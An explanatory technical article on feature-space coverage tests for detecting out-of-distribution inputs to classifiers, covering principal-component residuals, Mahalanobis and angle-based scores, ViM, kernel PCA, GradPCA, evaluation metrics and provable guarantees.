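# Feature-space coverage tests for classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs

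## What a coverage test checks

A feature-space coverage test runs alongside a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into a fixed list of classes. For each input, the classifier computes a list of internal numbers before answering. The test flags a new input if its list falls outside the region occupied by the lists from the training data. An input that passes is called a covered input. Researchers mostly classify such tests as "feature-based out-of-distribution detection", and engineers use them to decide when to set a classifier's answer aside or pass the case to a person.

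### Feature map and head

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe a neural-network classifier in the standard way, as two functions applied in turn. The first, the feature map, is nearly the whole network. It turns an input into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, usually taken from the last layer before the output. The second, the head, multiplies the feature vector by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score per class.

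A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into percentages by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the largest percentage is the classifier's answer, and that percentage is its confidence. Because of the exponential, modest gaps in score become large gaps in confidence. If a cat-or-dog classifier computes a score of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the odds are *e*⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, and the confidence is 99.3%.

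The percentages always add up to 100 over the classes on the list, which usually doesn't include "none of these". The network therefore has to assign a photograph of anything else to one of the listed classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a crab that a network confidently classifies as "clapping". Confidence can be high even on meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a network that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a network given ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 98% on new photographs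 of those classes, 84% on photographs of house numbers and 87% on uniform noise.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a partial mathematical explanation for networks built from the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. As almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, each class score eventually changes at a constant rate. Under a mild condition on the weights, these rates differ between classes, so the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values cannot.

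*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes diagnostic experiments on image benchmarks in which failures of softmax confidence were due more to feature overlap than to runaway scores. Foreign inputs produced final-layer features similar to those of the training classes. Overlap is a worse problem for coverage tests than runaway scores are, because if a foreign input has the same features as a training input, no test on those features can tell the two apart.

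### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Suppose a company trains a food-recognition app on its users' photographs of their meals. A photograph that one of those users takes of their lunch tomorrow is ID.

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in several ways, of which covariate shift and new-class shift matter most here. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule linking input to label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Under new-class shift, which most papers call semantic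 shift, some inputs belong to none of the training classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier.

The app should decline to classify a selfie, because any food label would be wrong. The night-time camera's answers may well be right, so its designers would normally want it to keep classifying images. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe new classes as the main target of OOD detection and treat covariate shift chiefly as a test of how well a model generalises. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want predictions only for scans that closely match the training data.

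The boundary between ID and OOD inputs is partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% at successive steps, with no clear point where the images became OOD. So experimenters follow a convention: they count the test images that belong with the training set as ID, and a different dataset or a distorted copy of the test images as OOD.

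Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradPCA* that no detector is best against every possible source of OOD inputs. They therefore prefer to define an input, whatever its source, as OOD if it lies outside the region where the training distribution can produce inputs. A coverage test applies the same idea to feature vectors.

### Principal components and the region they define

Many coverage tests measure how far a new feature vector lies from the training vectors, for instance from the average of each class or from its nearest neighbours. Others describe the region the training features occupy using principal components, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how much the training features vary along them.

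With only two features, each training input can be plotted as a dot on a plane, with the first feature on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. If the two features nearly always rise and fall together, the dots form a thin, cigar-shaped cloud through the origin, running from about (−4, −4) to (4, 4). The first principal component points along the cloud, where the dots spread most, and the second points across it, where they hardly spread.

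The test keeps the first component and drops the other. The first component gives the diagonal line through the cigar-shaped training data. This line is the principal subspace, the part of feature space that the test treats as familiar. The residual is the part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside this subspace, and its size is the distance from the input to the nearest point on the line. An input at (2, 2.2) has a residual of about 0.14 and looks like the training data. An input at (2, −2) has a residual of about 2.8 because, although each of its features is well within the usual range, no training input combined them in that way.

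The method misses an input at (20, 20), which is far from every training dot but lies exactly on the line, so its residual is zero. A test that also measures distance along the line would flag it.

Real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the line becomes a flat subspace with many dimensions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use such subspaces to filter features before scoring them. They keep just enough components to account for a chosen fraction of the variance in the training features.

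A test also needs a threshold. The tester computes a score for each input, such as the length of the residual, and picks a threshold that accepts most of a held-out set of ID inputs, typically 95% according to Wang and colleagues. In deployment, the test flags every input whose score exceeds the threshold. Much of the test's appeal is that it can be built without OOD examples and run without knowing the right answer.

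The test uses the whole feature vector rather than the head's output because the head discards information. A head that computes ten class scores from 512 features leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the feature vector can move without changing any score. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that exploited this by altering images drastically while keeping the scores nearly constant. The resulting images were unlike anything in the training set, but the network still classified them with high confidence. A test on the whole feature vector might detect such a change, which the class scores alone cannot reveal.

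### Three questions

There are three separate questions to ask about a classifier's input. The distribution question is whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. The feature question is whether its features are unlike the training features. The correctness question is whether the classifier will be right about it. Papers and product descriptions often confuse these questions, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had already presented the distribution and correctness questions as separate problems in 2016.

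Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the input and the source of the training data, so replacing the network with a better one doesn't change the answer. Whether the input's features fall inside the covered region also depends on the network and on the layer and region the tester chose. Whether the classification is correct depends on the network, including its head, and on the true label, which nobody has at deployment.

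A coverage test answers the feature question directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based methods can answer only this question, and that the field has been treating the result as an answer to the distribution question. Guérin and colleagues make a similar criticism, focusing on whether the model's output is correct. In their view, a safety monitor should catch the inputs on which a particular model errs, which they call "out-of-model-scope", and OOD detection is a proxy for that. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the distinction to monitoring an aircraft's runway detector, with separate monitors for departures from the training data and for abnormal model behaviour.

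A coverage test result is therefore evidence on the other two questions, but each inference depends on a further assumption. Inferring from an input's features whether it comes from the training distribution requires the network to compute features on which out-of-distribution inputs differ from training inputs. Training gives the network no particular reason to compute such features. A network trained only to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks can do so without any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and a dog's features may then fall among those of the cats.

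Inferring correctness from features is even harder. An input may be unusual only in directions that don't affect the class scores, so the test flags it even though the oddity doesn't change the classifier's answer. The classifier can also get familiar inputs wrong. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Tang and colleagues tested misclassifies 5.8% of ID test images, and a test that perfectly separated ID from OOD inputs would accept all of those images.

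How well a flag predicts an error also depends on the kind of shift. The classifier always mislabels inputs from new classes, so flagging one avoids a mistake. When the inputs are only darker or blurrier versions of the old classes, the classifier would have labeled some of the flagged ones correctly, so flagging them loses correct predictions.

### False alarms, misses and two common scores

A coverage test can raise a false alarm by flagging an input it should have accepted, or miss an input it should have flagged. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. For a medical classifier, a strict threshold sends many routine scans to a doctor, while a loose one lets strange scans through.

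What counts as an error depends on whether the test is meant to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs or misclassified ones. If the test flags a street scene at dusk that a model trained on daytime scenes classifies correctly, the flag is a success for the first purpose and a false alarm for the second. Most published figures measure OOD detection, using the in-distribution and OOD labels that the experimenters assigned.

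Two metrics recur throughout this literature. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the test wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a test scores 100 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, which make 10,000 pairs of one from each. If 70 of the OOD inputs score higher than every ID input, 7,000 pairs are in the right order. Each of the other 30 scores higher than 60 of the ID inputs and lower than 40, which adds 1,800 correctly ordered pairs. The AUROC is 8,800 out of 10,000, or 0.88. If the threshold accepts the 95 lowest-scoring ID inputs, the other 5 are false alarms. The test catches the 70 high-scoring OOD inputs and accepts the other 30, so the FPR95 is 30%.

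A detector can have the same AUROC even if its threshold rejects no OOD inputs. Suppose instead that each of the 100 OOD inputs scores higher than exactly 88 of the ID inputs. The AUROC is again 0.88, but a threshold that accepts 95 ID inputs now also accepts every OOD input, so the FPR95 is 100%.

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", has two meanings. In the usual convention, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) spells out and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows, "positive" means ID, so a false positive is an OOD input that the test fails to flag. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that other studies count OOD as positive, and that papers citing one another switch between the two without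 explanation. Under the reversed convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the test catches 95% of OOD inputs, and the test with the 30% FPR95 would score 40%.

Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. On 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, the same test would flag 70 of the OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

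AUROC can also measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, instead of ID inputs from OOD inputs, and the result can be very different. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured both for a part-of-speech tagging network trained on newspaper text, using the network's confidence as the score. The AUROC was 0.96 for separating correct labels from incorrect ones, but only 0.61 for separating newspaper words from weblog words.

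## How the tests are built

A coverage test requires a trained classifier, its training data and some linear algebra. The test doesn't change the classifier's weights, so an engineer can add it to a network that is already in use.

### Fitting the region

The tester first chooses which layer will supply the feature vectors. Most methods use the last layer before the head, where the classes are already nearly separated and the head only has to draw flat boundaries between them. Some networks rescale each feature vector just before the head, so the tester also has to choose whether to take the features before or after rescaling. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) reports that, on medical images, its own score worked better with features taken before rescaling, while rival scores worked better with features taken after it.

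The tester then runs training images through the network and records each image's feature vector. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tester takes the average of the recorded vectors, *μ*, as the centre of the region and subtracts it from every vector.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each feature. Each entry is the average, over the training inputs, of the product of two centred features. The entries on the diagonal are the variances of single features. The others show how strongly two features rise and fall together. If *h* stands for a training input's feature vector, the whole table is

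S = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

An eigenvector of the training features' covariance matrix S is a direction *u* that S scales without turning, so S*u* = *λu* for some number *λ*. The principal components are these eigenvectors, sorted from largest *λ* to smallest, and each *λ* is the variance of the training features along its component.

The tester keeps the first *k* components, and the choice of *k* varies widely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, preserved about 90% of the training signal, which took 256 of 2,048 components in an ImageNet network and 9 of 512 in a CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 components in any network with more than 1,500 features, and 512 in smaller ones.

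A small *k* leaves some ordinary variation in the residual, which can mask a small anomaly. Increasing *k* until the residual contains only directions that the training features hardly use reduces this problem, but more of a foreign input's deviation can then fall in the principal subspace, where the residual doesn't measure it. A tester with no OOD examples cannot directly determine the best *k*, though Wang and colleagues report that their results changed little over a wide range of values.

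Finally, the tester sets the threshold on held-out ID inputs. The components are the best possible fit to the training features and will fit new ones slightly less well, so a threshold set on the training features would flag more than 5% of new ID inputs.

### The scores

Each new input has a coordinate along every principal component, which is the dot product

tᵢ = uᵢ · (h − μ)

The coordinates *t*₁ to *t*ₖ describe the part of the feature vector inside the principal subspace, and *t*ₖ₊₁ to *t*ₙ describe the part outside it, where *n* is the number of features. Four of the common scores add up these coordinates in different ways.

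The residual length is the distance from the feature vector to the principal subspace:

residual length = √(tₖ₊₁² + … + tₙ²)

Papers often call it the reconstruction error because it is also the error that remains after compressing the feature vector to *k* numbers and reconstructing it from them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) proposed it as a score for image classifiers.

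The retained share compares the inside part with the whole:

retained share = (t₁² + … + tₖ²) / (t₁² + … + tₙ²)

This score runs from 0, for a vector perpendicular to the principal subspace, to 1, for a vector inside it. Its square root is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the subspace. A low value suggests that the input is out of distribution, whereas a high value does so for the other scores.

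Hotelling's T-squared, a statistic long familiar in industrial monitoring, measures how far out an input lies within the principal subspace:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Dividing by the variances puts all the directions on the same scale. A coordinate two standard deviations from the mean adds 4 to the total, whichever direction it lies in.

The full squared Mahalanobis distance extends the same sum to all *n* directions:

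squared Mahalanobis distance = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₙ²/λₙ

The squared Mahalanobis distance equals T² plus a weighted version of the squared residual, in which the squared component along each direction is divided by the variance of the training features in that direction. OOD researchers usually compute the distance from each class mean, using one within-class covariance matrix shared by all classes, and take the smallest result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a variant called Mahalanobis++, which first divides every feature vector by its length.

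A nearest-neighbour test stores the training features without fitting a subspace to them. Its score for a new input is the distance from that input's feature vector to the *k*-th nearest stored one, where *k* is now a number of neighbours. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) write in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this test works notably worse if each vector is not first divided by its length. The test can handle training features that form a region of any shape, but it must search the stored features for every new input.

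The simplest region is a box. For each feature *j*, the tester records the smallest and largest training values, and the test accepts a new input only if

minⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every feature j

The box test does not account for how features vary together. On the cigar-shaped cloud running from (−4, −4) to (4, 4), it accepts the input at (2, −2) and flags the one at (20, 20), the reverse of what the residual test does.

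A box also flags a larger share of ID inputs as the number of features grows. With 10,000 training inputs, a new ID input has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the training range on any given feature. With 512 independent features, the test would flag about 10% of new ID inputs.

### Four inputs scored

Suppose a network has three features, which have mean zero and variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 on the training data. The feature axes are then the principal components, with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.1, and the tester keeps the first two.

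| Input | Feature vector | Residual length | Retained share | T² | Full squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100.25 |
| C | (20, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| D, from a new class | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the training features are normally distributed, the thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution inputs are about 0.2 for the residual length, 6 for T² and 7.8 for the squared Mahalanobis distance.

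Input A is ordinary. It lies one standard deviation from the mean along each of the first two axes, and every test accepts it.

B's third coordinate is only 1, but the training features vary so little along that axis that 1 is ten standard deviations. B's residual length is five times the threshold. T² leaves out the third axis, so B's T² score is only 0.25, lower than A's, and the T² test does not flag B.

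C is ten standard deviations out along the first axis, so its T² is 100, far over the threshold. The residual test misses C because C lies exactly in the principal subspace. The retained share also misses C, because it is the same for (2, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0). A nearest-neighbour test that divides vectors by their lengths misses C too, since both points become (1, 0, 0).

The full Mahalanobis distance flags both B and C, but it needs a good estimate of the smallest variances. Nearly all of B's 100.25 comes from dividing by 0.01, and if the tester had estimated that variance at 0.001, the total would be about 1,000. A real network may have hundreds of directions with tiny variances, so estimation error alone can give an ordinary input a large score. If there are fewer training inputs than features, some estimated variances are exactly zero, and the formula requires dividing by zero. Running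 a residual test and a T² test together also flags both B and C, without dividing by any of the small variances.

D belongs to a new class, but the network gives it the same features as A, much like the dog whose features fall among those of the cats. Any score computed from these features is therefore the same for D and A, and the head gives both inputs the same label with the same confidence. To tell them apart, the tester would need other information, such as the output of an earlier layer or a second network.

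### Neural collapse

In the example, two of the three directions held nearly all the variance. Training a network for classification can concentrate the variance much further, through a process called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained networks of three designs on seven image datasets, and kept training them long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. During this phase, the last-layer features settled into a simple, highly symmetrical pattern.

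The features of each class shrank towards a single point, the class mean, so that every training photograph of a cat produced almost the same feature vector. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean and spread as far apart in angle as possible. For *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, seen from the overall mean, approaches −1/(*C* − 1). Three classes end up 120° apart in a plane, and ten classes about 96° apart. The head's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the head came, in effect, to pick the class with the nearest mean.

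This pattern makes the features nearly low-rank, meaning that they vary in only a few directions. The covariance matrix is the sum of a within-class part and a between-class part:

S = S(within) + S(between)

Collapse drives the within-class part of the training variance towards zero. The between-class part depends only on the *C* class means, which span at most *C* − 1 dimensions because they average to zero after centring. A ten-class network with 512 features should therefore have nearly all of its training variance in nine directions. Guan and colleagues kept that number of components for their 512-feature CIFAR-10 network.

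The retained share is nearly 1 for the training features, but averages 9/512, or about 0.02, for vectors pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions. This gap would help a coverage test detect foreign inputs if their features were random. However, foreign inputs pass through the same network, which has learned to push the features of any input towards those nine directions.

Collapse also creates a problem for tests that use a single centre. When ten classes have fully collapsed, every training feature has a T² of exactly 9. The overall mean has a T² and a residual of 0, although no training features lie there, so an input that lands near it looks more normal than any training input. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) plotted features from a CIFAR-10 network along the first two principal components and found a similar pattern, with the in-distribution classes in separate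 clusters and the out-of-distribution images near the origin. Measuring the distance to the nearest class mean instead of the overall mean avoids the problem.

How much features collapse depends on the network and the inputs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) show in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that features can collapse on the training images without collapsing on test images from the same distribution. When this happens, the features of new ID inputs are more spread out than those of the training inputs, which is another reason to set the threshold on held-out data.

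Collapse is also weaker in networks that start from broad pretraining. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a vision transformer pretrained on a large general dataset and then tuned to each task. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, within-class variation relative to between-class variation was about 18 times as large in the transformer as in the convolutional network. They suggest that pretraining has already given such a network directions for many classes outside the final list. A foreign input may then land in one of those directions instead of in unused space.

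### Measuring the angle instead of the distance

Neural collapse describes only the training inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues add the claim that, as training continues, the average feature vector of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to the class means of the ID data. They tracked this in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 other classes) and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The cosines between the OOD averages and the class means stayed close to zero.

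Their score, NeCo, follows from that claim. The tester fits principal components to the training features, projects the new feature vector onto the first *k* and divides the length of the projection by the length of the whole vector:

NeCo = ‖projection of h‖ / ‖h‖

The NeCo score is the square root of the retained share, except that NeCo measures *h* from the origin rather than the training mean. In the worked example the mean is zero, so B's NeCo score is √0.5, or about 0.71.

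Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, under exact collapse and exact perpendicularity, the average OOD feature vector has a NeCo score of zero. As they acknowledge, this does not determine the score of any single OOD input. In the three-feature example, two OOD inputs at (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) have an average of (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the principal subspace and has a score of zero. Each input, however, has a retained share of 0.9 and a NeCo score of 0.95. To cover individual inputs, Ben Ammar and colleagues must also assume that the OOD features form a cluster of their own, perpendicular to the ID classes.

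Guan and colleagues arrived at an angle from a different direction, by asking why the plain residual performs so badly. In an ImageNet network, they found that residual lengths for ID images and for four sets of OOD images overlapped heavily. To explain this, they split the residual length into two factors:

residual length = ‖h − μ‖ × sin θ

Here *θ* is the angle between the centred feature vector and the principal subspace. The angles were smaller for ID images, as hoped, but the ID feature vectors also lay further from the mean, and the two effects cancelled. Even under assumptions that Guan and colleagues chose to favour the opposite conclusion, the average squared distance from the mean was 393 for ID images and between 334 and 388 for the four OOD sets.

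For instance, an ID vector of length 10 at an angle of 10° to the subspace has a residual of 1.74. A foreign vector of length 4 at 25° has a residual of 1.69, so the plain residual test ranks the ID input as the stranger one. Guan and colleagues therefore divide the residual length by the length of the feature vector, and call the result the regularised reconstruction error:

r = residual length / ‖h‖

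For the two vectors above, with a mean of zero, *r* is 0.17 and 0.42, so it ranks them correctly. When the mean is zero, *r*² equals 1 minus the retained share, so *r* and NeCo rank inputs identically. Otherwise, they differ only in how they treat the mean. Guan and colleagues don't explain why ID features are longer, so it is hard to predict whether the correction will help on a new network.

Tests based on angles also have weaknesses. They miss C, as the table shows, and are unreliable for inputs close to the origin. In the worked example, an input at (0.05, 0.05, 0.1) is within one standard deviation of the mean on every axis, yet its retained share is only a third, lower than B's. Such inputs are rare when the training features lie far from the origin, as they do in a strongly collapsed network whose overall mean is at the origin.

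### Adding the class scores

A residual doesn't show which class an input resembles, or how strongly. Wang and colleagues argue that some out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect from the features and others from the class scores, so their method, ViM, uses both. It turns the residual into the score of an extra class that represents "none of these".

ViM first moves the origin of feature space to the point where all the class scores are zero, or as near to zero as the head allows. This point replaces the training mean as the centre, and the class scores then depend only on the shifted feature vector, with no added constants. The tester fits the principal subspace around the new origin and computes each input's residual length as before.

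Residual lengths and class scores have different scales, and the softmax is very sensitive to scale. ViM therefore multiplies the residual length by a constant *α*, which the tester computes once from the training data:

α = average of the largest class score / average residual length

The product joins the list of class scores *s*₁ to *s*_C, and the softmax percentage of the extra class is the ViM score:

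ViM = e^(α × residual length) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_C) + e^(α × residual length))

Suppose the largest class score averages 6 and the residual length averages 0.5 over the training data, so *α* is 12. A photograph that scores 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", with a residual length of 0.5, gets an extra-class score of 6 and a ViM score of 50%. If the residual length rises to 0.75, the extra-class score rises to 9 and the ViM score to 95%, although the classifier's own confidence in "cat" is still 99.3%.

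The combination works in the other direction too. If the photograph with the residual of 0.75 had a "cat" score of 12, its ViM score would be only 5%. Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

α × residual length − log(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_C))

The logarithm is usually close to the largest class score, so a high class score can offset a large residual. ViM is therefore still affected by some of the overconfidence that coverage tests are meant to avoid.

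Because *r* alone separates ID from OOD inputs only weakly, Guan and colleagues multiply 1 − *r* by the same logarithm, and a high score indicates an ID input. Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NeCo by the largest class score when they use it on vision transformers. These combined scores measure more than coverage, since two inputs with equally familiar features can get different scores depending on how decisively the head classifies them.

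### Curved regions and gradients

A flat subspace is often a poor description of where the training features lie. If one class sits near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1), an input at (0.7, 0.7) is in the same plane and has no residual, although no training input is near it. Fang and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch is why ordinary principal components separate ID from OOD features so badly. They use kernel PCA instead, which transforms the features non-linearly and then fits principal components to the result.

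The simpler method, CoP, uses the transformation from the nearest-neighbour test, on the reasoning that whatever makes that test work should also help here. It divides each feature vector by its length, then follows the usual steps of centring the vectors, computing the covariance and its eigenvectors, and measuring the residual length. This removes the difference in length that Guan and colleagues had identified, but does so before the fitting instead of afterwards.

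The fuller method, CoRP, adds a step after the division. It replaces each shortened vector *z* with a long list of *M* numbers, each of the form cos(*ω* · *z* + *b*), where *ω* is a random vector and *b* a random angle. The tester draws these once and uses the same ones for every input. Up to a constant factor, the dot product of two such lists is close to

e^(−γ × squared distance between the two vectors)

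This similarity measure equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant *γ*. The input halfway between two classes now resembles neither of them much, so a large part of its transformed vector falls outside the principal subspace, leaving a visible residual. The time needed to score an input depends on *M* and not on the number of training images, so CoRP is much faster than a nearest-neighbour search. Both methods still discard the length of the feature vector, so both would accept C.

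GradPCA (Seleznova and colleagues) replaces the feature vector with a gradient. An input's gradient has one number per network weight, which is the rate at which the largest class score changes with that weight. In well-trained classifiers, gradients tend to be similar within a class and dissimilar between classes. They therefore occupy a low-dimensional region with roughly one direction per class, much as collapsed features do.

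The obstacle is size. A network with ten million weights would need a covariance matrix with ten million rows and columns. GradPCA gets around this by keeping only the average gradient of each class:

1. Compute the average gradient of each of the *C* classes, and subtract the average of these averages from each one.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of the resulting vectors, which gives a table with only *C* rows and columns.
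3. Find the eigenvectors of this small table and convert them into principal components in the full space of gradients.
4. For a new input, compute the gradient, subtract the same overall average and project the result onto the first *k* components.
5. Divide the length of the projection by the length of the centred gradient, and flag the input if the ratio is below the threshold.

The ratio is the square root of the retained share, applied to gradients. Seleznova and colleagues chose it over the residual length because of Guan and colleagues' results. They prove conditions under which a flag is certain to be right.

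To save time, a tester can use the gradient for only some of the weights, but the choice of weights affects what the test can detect. The gradient for the head's weights depends only on the last-layer features and the top class, so it is the same for A and D. The gradient for earlier weights also depends on what happened in earlier layers, where a dog and a cat may still differ. With the gradient for earlier weights, GradPCA could in principle flag D, because it would use information missing from the last-layer features.

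### Weighting and choosing the discarded directions

The residual length weights all discarded directions equally, although features may vary far more along some than others in ordinary use. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 along one discarded direction and 0.01 along another. A deviation of 0.2 adds the same amount to the residual in either direction, even though it is a routine one standard deviation in the first and twenty standard deviations in the second.

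Di Salvo and colleagues designed MaRS to correct this. They train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector and then reconstructs it, on ID features. The residual *r* is the difference between the original vector and the reconstruction. They then compute the covariance matrix of the ID residuals, with eigenvectors *v*ᵢ and variances *λ*ᵢ, and score a new input by the squared Mahalanobis distance of its residual:

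MaRS = (v₁ · r)²/λ₁ + … + (vₙ · r)²/λₙ

In a network processing images of cells, over 90% of the variance in the ID residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Di Salvo and colleagues compared these residuals with those of cell images from an unrelated medical application. The squared size of the unrelated images' residuals, divided by that of the ID residuals, was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. The comparison covers only one pair of datasets, but it supports giving the low-variance directions more weight. That weighting again requires accurate estimates of small variances.

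Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, also look for the signal in low-variance directions. They fit one set of principal components, shared by all classes, to the variation within classes. They then score how much a new input varies along the components that methods of this kind usually discard. A second score measures how well the input's residual, taken relative to a selected class, matches the head's weights for that class. The aim is to detect out-of-distribution inputs even when they have large coordinates in the dominant directions.

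Gul and colleagues say this departs from earlier methods, which they describe as concentrating on the high-variance directions. That description is more accurate for NeCo than for ViM, whose residual already comes from the discarded components. The new parts of Gul and colleagues' method are the removal of class differences before choosing those components and the check against the head's weights.

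Other tests define the discarded directions differently. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier score, NuSA, that uses the head instead of the training variance. It measures the share of the feature vector lying in directions that affect the class scores. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the class labels to find the directions that best separate the training classes, and combines a score from that subspace with one from the remaining directions.

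*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps the usual projection and residual but uses example outliers to learn the subspace. These examples give the tester direct evidence about which directions matter, but the tester has to collect them. Wang and colleagues avoided OOD examples partly because they can bias a detector towards the particular outliers collected.

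## What can be proved about a single input

A threshold set on held-out data controls how often a coverage test flags ordinary inputs, but it doesn't prove anything about a single input. That requires a certificate, a statement that must be true whenever its assumptions hold. Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an input must lie outside the training distribution. A separate argument from linear regression gives an upper bound on the head's error for an input with a given residual.

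### Certain to be outside

The main theorem behind GradPCA assumes an ideal case in which the tester knows the true covariance matrix of the training distribution, not just an estimate from a sample. The range of this matrix is the smallest subspace that contains the training features. If a network has three features and the third is zero for every input the training distribution can produce, the range is the plane of the first two.

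By the theorem, a new input is outside the support of the training distribution if any part of its feature vector, however small, lies outside the range. The support is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce or come arbitrarily close to producing. The only condition is that the feature map is continuous at the new input, so that nearby inputs have nearby features.

Let *r* be the residual of the new input, the part of its feature vector outside the range. The average squared component of the training features along *r* is zero because *r* is perpendicular to the range. The new input has a nonzero component along *r* and, by continuity, so does every input close enough to it. If the new input were in the support, the training distribution would sometimes produce one of those nearby inputs and, since squares can't be negative, the average would be above zero. The new input therefore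 can't be in the support.

The last-layer features of a ReLU network are continuous everywhere, but the gradients that GradPCA uses jump where a unit switches on or off and where the leading class changes. The theorem does not cover inputs at exactly those points.

The theorem holds for a training distribution of any shape and for foreign inputs from any source, and its conclusion is certain rather than probable. It can prove that an input is outside the support but not that an input is inside it, because a foreign input's features may also lie in the range, as in the example of the dog among the cats. It also does not prove that the classifier is wrong about an input.

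No test can remove the first limitation entirely. Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any test and any training distribution, there is some source of OOD inputs on which the test does no better than guessing. If the test flags 5% of ID inputs, this is true of any OOD source whose inputs it flags at most 5% of the time.

### When the covariance is an estimate

A second theorem allows for error in the covariance matrix. It needs the true range to have a known number of dimensions, *C*, and it involves two further quantities. *L* is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true covariance, which is the variance along the weakest direction that the training features really use. The estimation error *e* is the most by which the estimated variance along any direction differs from the true one. An input is certain to be outside the support if

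retained share < 1 − 2e/(L − e)

where the tester computes the retained share from the first *C* estimated components. Estimation error tilts the estimated subspace away from the true range, and the tilt can change the retained share by at most 2*e*/(*L* − *e*). Only a larger shortfall proves anything.

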